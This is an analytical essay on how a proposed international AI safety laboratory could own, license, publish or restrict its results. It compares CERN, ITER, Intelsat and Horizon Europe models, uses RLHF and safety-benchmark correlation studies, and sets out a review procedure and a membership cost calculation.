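The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published a plan for a European laboratory. In Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, the terms for an AI model would depend on how dangerous it was:

- The laboratory would at first release its models openly, so that start-ups could build on them.
- If a model were too dangerous to release, qualified companies could receive its weights "in exchange for program funding".
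- If even that were too risky, the laboratory would keep the weights and let customers use the model through its own service.

Anyone could use the openly released models, and full members would also have access to the most sensitive ones, so a state would benefit more from membership as the models became more dangerous. Partial members would pay less and work only on less sensitive research and products. The laboratory could refuse a company from a full member state if the company had worrying ties to an untrusted government, and it could expel a member for passing on technology without permission.

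Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that the laboratory would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. Most of that would come from the EU, governments and early private partners. The laboratory would also earn income from licence fees, renting out spare computing capacity and industry funding for particular programmes. A company that funded a programme could receive partial intellectual property rights, which might conflict with open release. For example, a drug company that paid for a model of how proteins behave would probably not want its competitors to download it for free.

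Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed terms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The note includes a draft treaty for an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", and carries a caveat that the note is work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics. The organisation would hire one or more companies to develop the AI and would own the resulting intellectual property, including the models. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment.

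The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would hold 15% between them. All countries "in good standing", which among other things must not train very large models without permission, would receive another 10%. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Non-members in good standing could also pay to use the models the organisation chose to make available, but would not receive the weights.

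Under the draft treaty, the organisation would need two-thirds of the votes to transfer intellectual property to a private company or to release a model's weights. Votes are proportional to shares, but companies' shares carry none. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were left out of the count, the US holding of 52% would be worth 67.5% of the votes (52 of the remaining 77). The United States could then give the technology to an American company without anyone else's agreement. Forethought's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, a safeguard that the draft treaty omits but would need.

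The draft treaty does not require the organisation to publish safety research. It also has no terms for the methods the contractor brings, although the contractor would probably be a leading AI company that knows far more than the organisation.

| Proposal | Who owns the results | What members get | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Members together, or an owner that licenses them | Ownership or affordable licences for commercial results | Safety results |
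| Blueprint (Abecassis and colleagues) | For the founders to decide | Equal licensing rights, or rights based on contributions | For the founders to decide |
| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | The laboratory licenses its models; private funders may get partial rights | Access according to membership tier | Openly released models; work on some programmes |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | The organisation | Profits and votes based on investment | Paid use of some models and a share of profits, if in good standing |

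Only Ho and colleagues propose a separate rule that safety results be published. The more a proposed laboratory would compete with AI companies, the less its proposers promise the rest of the world. This is understandable, because a state that spends billions to catch up with American companies will be reluctant to give them its methods.

### The rules a European laboratory would start from

Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up their laboratory as a joint undertaking, a type of body that the EU creates to run research with industry and governments. One joint undertaking, which buys and operates supercomputers, was working ten months after it was proposed, whereas a new treaty organisation could take years. A joint undertaking can earn money from licences, and its governing board can distribute surplus income to the members.

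A joint undertaking funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, follows the programme's intellectual property rules, under which whoever generates a result owns it, unless the undertaking's founding regulation changes them. If a Finnish university and a German company invent a training method together in a Horizon project, and nobody can separate their contributions, they own it jointly. Unless they agree otherwise, either can grant non-exclusive licences to outsiders if it gives the other 45 days' notice and fair compensation.

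The other participants in the project get rights according to purpose, much as ITER's members do:

- A French institute in the same project can use the method free of charge to do its share of the work.
- If it needs the method to exploit its own results, for example in a product, the owners must license it on fair and reasonable terms, which can include a free licence. The institute normally has to ask within a year of the project's end.
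- The same distinction applies to background intellectual property, but its owner can declare legal restrictions or limits before signing the grant agreement. A company could therefore bring one model to the project and keep its other models out.

The states that funded the research have much weaker rights to the results. EU institutions can use the results free of charge for their own policy work, but not commercially. National governments have a similar right only in civil security research. If Poland had no participant in the project, neither its government nor its companies could demand a licence to the training method, even though Polish taxpayers helped pay for it.

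Participants must make their scientific papers free to read on publication, and the usual rule for data is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Before publishing, they can protect a result that has commercial value. Some grants also let the funding body object if an owner wants to transfer or exclusively license a result to an organisation in a country outside the programme. This right can last up to four years after the project.

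Horizon Europe's ownership rules suit only one of the two kinds of research proposed in *Building CERN for AI*. Petropoulos and colleagues want partner universities and companies to do some of the research, and under Horizon's rules those partners would own their results. Other teams would work inside the laboratory on large models and sensitive topics, and the laboratory would need to own their work to license it. Its founding regulation would therefore have to set different rules for the two kinds of research. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, and its successor's rules may differ.

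The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), an EU initiative that officials have compared to CERN, began as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe. It is a virtual institute that coordinates money, data, researchers and computing time across existing organisations, mainly to help scientists use AI. Under the usual Horizon grant rules, participants own what they produce. RAISE therefore avoids the dispute over central ownership, but it has no collection of models to license on behalf of the member states.

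### Whether companies would share their methods

Ho and colleagues expect AI companies to be reluctant to let an outside laboratory study their models. A visiting researcher with enough access to a model could copy its weights, train an imitation on its answers, or work out how to build a similar one. Any of these could end the company's lead and spread a dangerous technology.

They suggest admitting fewer members, dividing up sensitive information and reviewing results internally before release. They also argue that many researchers need less access than companies fear. People who write tests can send questions to a model through an ordinary interface without receiving its weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, but may not need those of the newest model.

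The UK institute's work supports the point about testing, since companies have repeatedly let it examine models before release. The laboratory could also study models whose weights are public. Abecassis and colleagues give figures for how far these lag behind the best closed models, from about three months for certain abilities to more than six. Models with public weights would be good enough for many studies of how models work, but they would not reveal how a company trained its latest model, which may be what safety researchers most need to know if the training caused the problem.

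Companies sometimes offer more than access to a finished model. In December 2025 Google DeepMind said it would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the UK institute for joint safety research. The company can choose what to share and can stop at any time, so the arrangement doesn't show that it would accept a binding duty to share with a dozen governments.

The proposals offer companies different reasons to take part. Petropoulos and colleagues would give companies that fund a programme some of the rights to its results. Under Forethought's proposal, companies would be paid to do the development, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford, and could buy shares. The proposal by Abecassis and colleagues relies least on existing AI companies, because its members would hire leading researchers and build the models themselves. They note that 87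 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But an American working in London or a Canadian working in California would count towards the 87, so the figure is of little use for estimating how many would move.

The European Future AI Initiative gives some evidence of what companies will contribute. The two private partners that Libnanews names supply chips and computing services, so they may gain customers if the laboratory succeeds. OpenAI or Anthropic would have much more to lose, because they could be giving a rival the methods behind a leading AI model. An international laboratory can probably get support from computing companies, but only limited access to AI developers' models and few of their training methods.

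A new laboratory could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, which would let researchers work for both. This would help the laboratory learn about current models, but each researcher's contracts would have to specify which projects belong to which employer.

### Whether enforcement matters more

Critics can argue that governments should work on binding rules before paying for another laboratory, because a safety method has no effect if developers do not use it. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents. They did not ask for a joint research laboratory. According to CNA, they said that voluntary commitments by companies were not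 enough.

Not everyone agrees that a new body is needed. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Act was enough to deal with AI systems that escape control. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, has argued that recent incidents were mainly engineering failures.

The people who propose laboratories do not reject enforcement. Yoshua Bengio signed the scientists' letter and co-wrote both *International Institutions for Advanced AI* and the blueprint for bridge powers. Ho and colleagues describe a separate organisation to set standards and perhaps check compliance, and expect the AI Safety Project to work on the technical methods. Regulators need these methods because they can't require developers to contain an AI system if nobody knows how.

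Forethought proposes an organisation that would combine research with enforcement. A country that trained very large models without permission would lose access to the organisation's models and to all AI-related trade. These penalties could work only if the organisation's models were much better than the alternatives, because a country that could download a good model for free, or buy one from a rival power, would have little to fear from them.

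If governments made the training method in the opening example compulsory, whoever held the patent on it could charge every developer that had to use it. Before standards organisations adopt a technology, they commonly deal with this problem by asking patent holders to promise licences on reasonable terms or free of charge. An international laboratory that wanted regulators to adopt its methods should make a similar promise at the start. It would give up licence income from its most widely used inventions, and its members would need to accept that before approving the budget.

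## Telling safety results from commercially valuable ones

A laboratory that promises to give away its safety methods needs a way to recognise them. Ho and colleagues would treat safety results and commercial ones differently, but they do not explain how to tell them apart. The founders could sort results by research topic, by intended use or by type of output. A safety laboratory might produce any of these five results, and they show how well each rule would work:

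- A set of test questions that measures how much a model knows about making biological weapons.
- A tool for inspecting a model's internal workings, so that researchers can see what it computes on the way to an answer.
- A training method that makes models follow instructions.
- A chip design that lets inspectors verify an agreement between states, for instance by recording how much computing power went into a training run.
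- The weights of a model that the laboratory built to be safe.

### Three sorting rules

The table gives a plausible version of each rule. Under the topic rule, the treaty lists safety topics and the laboratory publishes all its results on them. The intended-use rule resembles ITER's, with free licences for research and paid ones for commercial use. Under the output rule, the laboratory publishes papers, data and software but licenses hardware and models.

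| Result | By topic | By intended use | By type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological test questions | Publish | Free for safety research, paid for testing products | Publish, as data |
| Inspection tool | Publish | Free for safety research, paid for improving products | Publish, as software |
| Training method | Publish | Free for safety research, paid for commercial models | Publish, as a paper |
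| Verification chip | Publish | Free for inspectors, paid for chip makers | License, as hardware |
| Safe model's weights | Publish | Free for safety research, paid for products | License, as a model |

The topic rule requires sharing all five results. That is right for the inspection tool and probably for the chip, but bad for the biological questions, which could help somebody build a model for weapons work. Sharing the weights is also risky, because anyone who downloads a safe model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Sharing the training method gives away something companies would pay for, which the members may or may not have intended.

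The intended-use rule depends on telling safety users from commercial ones, but they are often the same people. A company that tests its model for biological knowledge before selling it has both purposes, and a fee would discourage testing that the laboratory wants. An engineer could use the same inspection tool to find out why a model lies and to make it cheaper to run. Chip makers have to build the verification design into products they sell before any inspector can use it. A bank would choose a model for its safety, so safety itself has commercial value. For weights and training methods, the laboratory might also have only a contract to enforce the distinction.

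The output rule is the easiest to apply, since few people will argue about whether something is a chip design. But outputs of the same type can differ greatly in danger and value. Under this rule, the laboratory would publish the biological questions along with a harmless arithmetic test. It would license the chip, although states that rely on the chip to check on each other need to examine the design freely. It would publish the training method because it comes as a paper, even if the method is worth more than the weights the laboratory would license. The types can also overlap. Some inspection tools are partly software and partly weights, because they consist largely of a small model trained on the internal signals of a bigger one.

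### How a safety method became a commercial one

The training method has a real counterpart, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and colleagues prototyped it in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person looks at two examples of an AI system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The system then practises and receives a reward when the reward model predicts that a person would approve. Collecting the judgements was cheap for the tasks of the time. About 5,000 of them took roughly five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

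Christiano worked on RLHF for safety reasons. According to the forum post *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, he called RLHF a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

Five years later, OpenAI used RLHF to make its language model GPT-3 follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the retrained model's answers to the original's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the original's prompt included worked examples. People also preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many, to those of the full-sized original. The smaller model costs far less to run, so this was a commercial result as well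 as a safety one. OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, in November 2022.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his reasons for the research but addressed the argument that it had done harm overall. One commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of research investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Another participant replied that the team behind ChatGPT would have built RLHF, or something equally good, anyway. Both could be right, since a method can be very valuable even if somebody else would soon have found it.

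A reviewer in 2017 would have called RLHF a safety result under any of the three rules, because it was on a safety topic, its inventors intended it for safety, and it was published as a paper. By the end of 2022, a reviewer could reasonably have called it the most commercially important training method of the year. The laboratory can't take back a publication, so it has to decide whether to publish based on what it knows at the time, and it will sometimes give away something valuable.

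That may be less of a loss than it seems. RLHF was commercially valuable because it made models better at doing what people asked, which safety researchers also wanted. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique with a low "safety tax", meaning that it is easy to add and barely reduces the model's general ability. RLHF improved the product, so its safety tax was effectively negative. If a laboratory sold every method like RLHF and gave away the rest, its free methods would mostly be the ones developers had least reason to use.

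### Whether measurement can settle the question

Reviewers might prefer a numerical measure to a debate about whether to label a result safety or capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. The title means presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and combined them into one number for each model:

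capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's score on one test, rescaled so that the average model gets 0. The weights w come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer model, and calculated how well the capability ranking agreed with each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed.

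| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Used in research on supervising very capable models | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
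| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, two tests of general ability correlated at about 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, so a developer could raise its score on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model. On the benchmarks with strongly negative correlations, more capable models did worse.

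If a laboratory used TruthfulQA to prove that the opening example's method for reducing invented facts was a safety result, it would be using a test that mostly ranks models by general ability.

The topic rule also looks worse given how people use the label "safety". Ren and colleagues give three reasons why people call capability research "safety": a safety team did it, a company wants good publicity, or a researcher wants a grant. If a laboratory published everything on a list of safety topics and sold the rest, its staff and members would have more reasons to argue about the label.

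However, the laboratory has to classify methods, and the correlations only describe benchmarks. A training method could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model better at anything else. To find out whether it does, the laboratory would need to apply the method to one model and compare its safety and capability scores before and after. Ren and colleagues note that some fields have a norm of holding the model constant in this way, but they expect researchers to drop that norm once a benchmark becomes popular.

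Capability is also an imperfect guide to commercial value. Resistance to jailbreaks had a low correlation with capability, yet a bank would pay for a chatbot that customers could not trick. The study did not cover tools for inspecting models, so it doesn't apply to that result.

### What later studies found

Later studies confirm much of this but suggest that a simple cut-off is less reliable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Some benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other benchmarks with the same label. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, and for wrongly refusing harmless ones, measured something more distinct.

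Desai and colleagues also devised a relabelling test that the laboratory's reviewers could use. It checks whether a benchmark's ranking of models is closer to the rankings from benchmarks with the same label or to those from benchmarks with a rival label. When they scored BBQ, a popular test of social bias, by accuracy, its ranking was closer to those from the reasoning tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be sexist, or it may just be bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so the laboratory could run a new benchmark on some of the same models fairly cheaply.

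Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend on how it is scored. They studied R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of an AI agent's actions from unsafe ones. When they scored the models on both kinds of record, the correlation with MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 0.71. When they counted only how often a model recognised a safe record as safe, it was 0.16. The choice of models also mattered, because the second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tried.

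A member could therefore cite 0.71 to argue that R-Judge is a capability test, or 0.16 to argue that it is a safety test. The laboratory should choose the measure and the models before anyone sees the results, and treat the outcome as one piece of evidence.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, is more encouraging. It concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated, and that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerabilities substantially more than general improvement would predict. Some safety results can therefore be separated from capability gains, even if no single test identifies them.

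### Safety research that rival states could share

Some members of an international laboratory may be rivals, and they will worry about how a result could help each other's AI programmes as well as about income. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of working together. Joint research could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets such as weaknesses in a country's power grid, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage.

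They assess four areas of research against these risks:

- **Verification**, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems and computing centres, is one of the two more suitable areas. Checking how much computing power somebody used does little to improve a model. But designing the hardware may require sensitive knowledge of existing chips, and a partner could hide a flaw that later lets it fake compliance.
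- **Protocols**, such as common definitions of an AI incident or standards for protecting model weights, are the other. They mostly codify what all sides already know. The main danger is that states and companies bend the standards to suit themselves.
- **Infrastructure**, such as shared computing centres, is more difficult because people can use it for almost anything. General testing software like the UK institute's Inspect carries less risk.
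- **Evaluations** vary with their subject. Rivals could share tests for bias or false statements, but tests of cyberattack skills may reveal sensitive information. Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model during a test can also improve the model in ordinary use.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification technology in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. This supports publishing the chip design whatever its commercial value, because a state will not trust a chip it can't examine. They also name RLHF as a technique that improves safety and capability together, so sharing the training method would worry a state that is ahead of its rivals.

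Their analysis relies on reasoned judgements and does not measure the benefits of cooperation. It also covers whether rivals can safely research a topic together, which is slightly different from whether a laboratory can safely publish its findings. If rivals can safely work together, the findings will often be safe to publish too, since the most worrying state has already seen them. However, two governments might safely share a test for biological weapons knowledge that neither would want a terrorist to read.

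### Results too dangerous to publish

The biological test questions belong in a third category, for results that the laboratory should neither publish nor sell freely. Danger is hard to judge from a topic or a type of output, because safety depends on who is using the system and for what. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help somebody cause harm.

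The laboratory can often split a dangerous result and publish part of it. WMDP, the weapons benchmark in the table of correlations, is public because its questions cover related knowledge and its makers removed sensitive information before release. A laboratory could publish a similar substitute, describe its method and report models' scores, while withholding the most revealing questions. Bucknall and colleagues give a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation, because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

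The laboratory should decide on secrecy for security separately from secrecy for profit, even though the two look the same to outsiders. Suppose a drug company offers €5 million for the biological questions because it wants to know which models understand viruses. If the laboratory kept the questions secret for profit, it should take the money. If it kept them secret for security, it should first check who would see them and how the company would protect them, and refuse if either was unsatisfactory. In that case, it should also give them free to a government institute that needs them, can protect them and has no budget.

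Commercial and security secrecy should also end at different times. A commercial delay can have a fixed end date, such as the day the laboratory files for a patent. A security restriction should last as long as the danger does, which may be decades or only until another group publishes the same result. If one committee decided both questions at once, a member could cite the risk of terrorism when it wanted to protect its companies, and nobody would be able to tell whether the decision was made for security or commercial reasons.

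A list of dangerous questions that nobody is allowed to sell also might not qualify as a trade secret, so the laboratory would have to protect it through confidentiality contracts and the members' own security laws.

### How export controls affect publication

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists, and to check the topic of their research against lists such as the US Commerce Control List.

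Export control laws generally treat open publication more leniently than private sharing. US rules mostly do not apply to technology already available to the public without restriction, or to the results of fundamental research that scientists are free to publish. The EU's rules exempt information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

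Under export controls, a laboratory might need a licence to send a chip design privately to a member state but not to publish the same design worldwide. Under US rules, even showing or describing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export to her country. Export controls therefore make members-only sharing the hardest arrangement, and several of the proposals for AI laboratories rely on it.

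A review before publication can also affect the exemption. Under the US rules, work normally keeps the exemption during a short delay to check for patentable inventions or a sponsor's confidential information. If researchers accept a wider restriction on publishing, their work may lose the exemption until the restriction is lifted. A laboratory with a security panel should therefore assume that its unpublished work could be subject to control, and decide quickly whether to publish it.

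Governments sometimes use export controls to review scientific papers. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he published research on how bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. He applied under protest and received it. A Dutch court agreed with the government in 2013 that the exemption for basic research did not cover his work, but a higher court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied. A host state could make the same demand of an AI laboratory that wrote about biological weapons knowledge.

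Export rules for model weights have been less stable. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not of models that anyone could download. In May 2025 the next administration said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. A founding treaty that will last for decades should not depend on today's exemptions staying in place.

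Patenting a result can still delay or prevent its publication. The US government can order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and an inventor in the United States normally needs permission before filing first in another country. A laboratory with American staff would have to allow time for this before it could patent and then publish.

### A decision procedure

None of the sorting rules works well alone, so the founders would do better to agree on who decides, by when and on what grounds. A procedure could run as follows, with periods that the founders can adjust:

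1. On day 0, the researchers disclose the result on a short form. They describe what it does, who might use it, whether it could help somebody cause harm and whether it depends on a company's background property.
2. By day 14, a security panel decides whether publication could cause serious harm. It can clear the result, ask for parts to come out or restrict it.
3. By day 42, a separate licensing panel decides whether to delay a cleared result, file for a patent or charge for some uses. This gives the panel four weeks, the same time that CERN allows for its patent decisions.
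4. On day 60, the laboratory publishes the result, unless one of the panels has decided otherwise in writing.

The default matters most when people disagree or are busy. If publication required approval, a member could block a result by asking for another meeting. With a default to publish, anyone who wants a restriction has to justify it before the deadline. The security panel should be able to extend its own deadline once, because publishing a weapons test by accident would be much worse than publishing it a month late.

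The reviewers should have no financial interest in the decision. They should not own shares in AI companies, work or consult for them, or represent a ministry that would receive licence income. This will exclude many of the people who understand the results best, so the panels could hear from company experts as witnesses, as long as those experts leave before the panel decides.

Each panel should give written reasons for its decisions. The licensing panel can publish its reasons in full, but the security panel may have to publish a summary and give the details to a few cleared officials from different members. The laboratory would then have a record of past decisions, which would make it easier to notice if the panels treated similar results differently.

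The researchers, any member state and any outside developer should have two weeks to appeal to a third group. A security appeal should stop publication until the group decides. A licensing appeal should delay it for no more than 30 days, since a member could otherwise use appeals to give its companies more time.

The security panel would probably restrict the biological questions but clear a public substitute. The laboratory would probably release the inspection tool under an open-source licence, publish the chip design, and license any patents on the design free of charge to every manufacturer. It would probably publish the training method too, after applying for a patent if one looked worthwhile, and could then charge large developers to use the method while letting safety researchers use it for nothing. The weights are the hardest case. The security panel would need tests of how easily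 somebody could remove the safeguards, and if removal was easy, the laboratory could keep the file and let people use the model on the laboratory's computers.

### Members that gain from calling a result commercial

If outside developers would pay €24 million a year to use the training method and the twelve members share the income equally, each member gets €2 million a year by calling it a commercial result. The state with two AI companies also gets an advantage over the thirteenth state, whose company has to pay. If the members call it a safety result and give it away, they receive nothing directly. All twelve therefore have a financial reason to vote for "commercial", even though they disagree about almost everything else.

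Users of AI models whose developers decide not to pay for a licence lose out, and many of them live in countries with no vote. Members would also benefit from safer models abroad, but no finance ministry can record that benefit in its accounts. A vote of the governing council is therefore a poor way to classify results. Independent reviewers help, and putting licence income into the laboratory's research budget, as CERN and EMBL do, would help further because no state would profit directly from a classification.

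A member could still try to influence the panels by choosing the evidence, as the two R-Judge figures show. The laboratory can prevent some of this by fixing its tests in advance and having its own staff run them. A member might also nominate sympathetic reviewers, so the laboratory should draw reviewers by lot from a list that all members have approved.

A member trying to protect a national company would do better to argue that a result is dangerous than to ask for a commercial delay, because security restrictions have no fixed end date and come with fewer published reasons. To discourage this, the procedure should bar everyone, including companies in member states, from selling a result or using it in a product while it is under a security restriction. Those who need the result for testing or defence should get it on equal terms. The security panel should also review each restriction every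 year and lift it unless somebody can still explain why the result is dangerous.

Under this rule, if a dangerous result also contained the best available fix for a fault in commercial models, the companies would have to wait for the fix. The panel could allow an exception for urgent repairs, provided every developer with adequate security could get the fix at the same time.

The procedure is weakest before day 0. An engineer on loan from a company might notice that an experiment has commercial promise, leave it out of her report and finish it after she returns to the company. An AI laboratory could copy Fusion for Energy's two-year rule on contractors' later patent applications, but the rule would miss a company that secretly used the method to train its next model and never applied for a patent.

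## What keeps member states paying

A laboratory that sorts its results fairly will give many of them away, and a state can use those whether it belongs or not. Its finance ministry will therefore look for a member benefit, meaning something the state gets from belonging that it would not get from outside. Earlier international projects have offered very different ones:

| Body | Who owns inventions | What it publishes | Members' terms | Outsiders' terms | What a leaving state keeps |
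|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | CERN, sometimes with partner institutes | Scientific results | Some preference for their companies, but no discount | Can apply for the same licences | Access to published results; its companies' licence contracts |
| ITER | The member, contractor or central organisation that made them | Scientific results, after time to patent | Free for public fusion research; equal terms for commercial fusion | Only under rules that every member approves | Existing licences and other rights it has acquired |
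| Intelsat, from 1973 | Contractors | Technical information went to members on request | Free for Intelsat's own system; fair terms for other uses | Whatever the contractor agreed | Rights it had acquired, and the value of its share |
| ESA | Mostly contractors | Scientific results, after a head start for the scientists involved | Free for participating states' public space programmes; negotiated licences for companies | Possible after a review | Rights it acquired before its exit took effect |
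| EMBL | Not public | Nearly all its papers, data and software | Same as outsiders | Open data; patents licensed through EMBLEM | The same access as before |
| CGIAR | Its research centres | Results, promptly and broadly | Nothing special for funders | Open to public research; some exclusive commercial licences | The same access as before |
| Human Genome Project | Nobody claimed the raw sequence | Raw data, at once | Same as outsiders | Free | The same access as before |

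The Medicines Patent Pool is not in the table because it does no research and has no member states. For ITER, Intelsat and ESA, the entries in the last column come from their treaties. (JAXA, Japan's space agency, hosts a copy of the ESA article.) For the other bodies, the entries follow mostly from their openness, since a state can't lose access to data that anyone may download.

ESA's head start is an unusual benefit because it expires automatically. Under the ESA Convention (FCDO, 1981), the Agency must publish scientific results, but only after the scientists responsible for the experiments have used them. That suits astronomers, who want to publish first. In AI, a few months' head start could be worth a lot of money, and it would delay outsiders' access to safer methods.

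### A calculation for one state

The value of a licence to a member depends on what outsiders pay for the same thing. The following calculation is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A state joins if

s + min(v, f) − g > c

- c is its yearly contribution.
- s is the value to the state of the extra safety research that its contribution buys. Research that the other members would have paid for anyway doesn't count, because the state can read it from outside.
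- v is the value of a licence to the state's companies.
- f is the fee for outsiders, and g is the fee for members.

A company in a non-member state buys a licence only if the licence's value to it, v, exceeds the fee, f. It then gains v − f, and otherwise gains nothing. A company in a member state gains v − g, assuming the member fee, g, is below v. The difference between the two gains, min(v, f) − g, is the licensing part of the member benefit.

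Suppose the contribution is 100, the extra research is worth 40, the licence is worth 150 and members pay 10:

| Outside fee | Licensing part | With safety research | Does the state join? | Would its companies buy the licence from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 80 | No | Yes |
| 70 | 60 | 100 | Could go either way | Yes |
| 80 | 70 | 110 | Yes | Yes |
| 150 | 140 | 180 | Yes | Could go either way |
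| 200 | 140 | 180 | Yes | No |

Raising the outside fee above 150 gives the state no further reason to join and stops outsiders from using the method. Even at a fee of 80, a start-up that values the licence at 30 would go without it, and if the licence covers a safety method, the start-up's models will be less safe. The fee would help fund the laboratory but reduce the safety it exists to provide.

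The discount also doesn't help a state without AI companies. Such a state's v is close to zero, so it gets research worth 40 for a contribution of 100 and stays out. Eleven of the twelve members in the opening example are in this position.

### Scaling contributions and fees by income

Asking poorer states to pay less, which seems the obvious remedy, also reduces the amount of research they fund. For example, a second state might have a tenth of the first one's income and companies that value the licence at 15. Because its economy is smaller, the same piece of safety research is worth only a tenth as much to it. If it also contributes a tenth as much, it funds a tenth as much research, so the research it funds is worth 0.4 to it, compared with 40 for the first state.

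| Arrangement | Contribution | Extra research | Outside fee | Member fee | Licensing part | Total benefit | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing scaled | 100 | 4 | 80 | 10 | 5 | 9 | No |
| Contribution and member fee scaled | 10 | 0.4 | 80 | 1 | 14 | 14.4 | Yes |
| Contribution and both fees scaled | 10 | 0.4 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7.4 | No |

The state joins only under the second arrangement, because its companies would have to pay the full 80 if it stayed out. They could not afford that, so a poor country that stayed out would go without the method. Scaling the outside fee as well is kinder to such countries, but the state can then get nearly everything a member gets for 8 without joining. A laboratory therefore cannot offer cheap licences to poor non-members and also use expensive ones to persuade their governments to join.

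I would not try to solve this by adjusting the fees.

 Poor countries should get safety methods free whether they join or not, and the few that want a vote could pay a token contribution.

The result reverses for large states. A state two and a half times the size of the first would contribute 250, and the research this buys would be worth 40 × 2.5 × 2.5, or 250, to it. Even if the laboratory gave everything away, leaving no licensing benefit, this state would break even and a larger one would come out ahead. The calculation makes the generous assumptions that the value of safety grows in step with the economy and that the hundredth researcher is as useful as the first. Still, it suggests that a few large funders could sustain an open laboratory more easily than many small ones.

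### Benefits other than a cheaper licence

A guarantee of supply can matter more than a discount. Abecassis and colleagues propose offering members "guaranteed, cheap access" to jointly developed models, because a foreign supplier could cut them off. In the earlier example, the first state did not join when the outside fee was 50. If outsiders also face a 30% risk of refusal, their expected gain falls from 100 to 70. A member still gains 140, so the licensing part rises from 40 to 70. This brings the total to 110, which is enough for the state to join.

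Giving members access to a running model also conflicts less with openness than giving them a licence to a method. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with use. A laboratory could therefore publish its safety methods, reserve computing time for members and charge non-members for access.

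The treaty can also persuade states to pay, without any intellectual property, if it takes effect only once all twelve have joined. In the calculation above, the laboratory would exist with or without the state. If it needs all twelve members, each state pays 100 and gets a research programme it values at 480 (12 × 40), even if the laboratory publishes everything.

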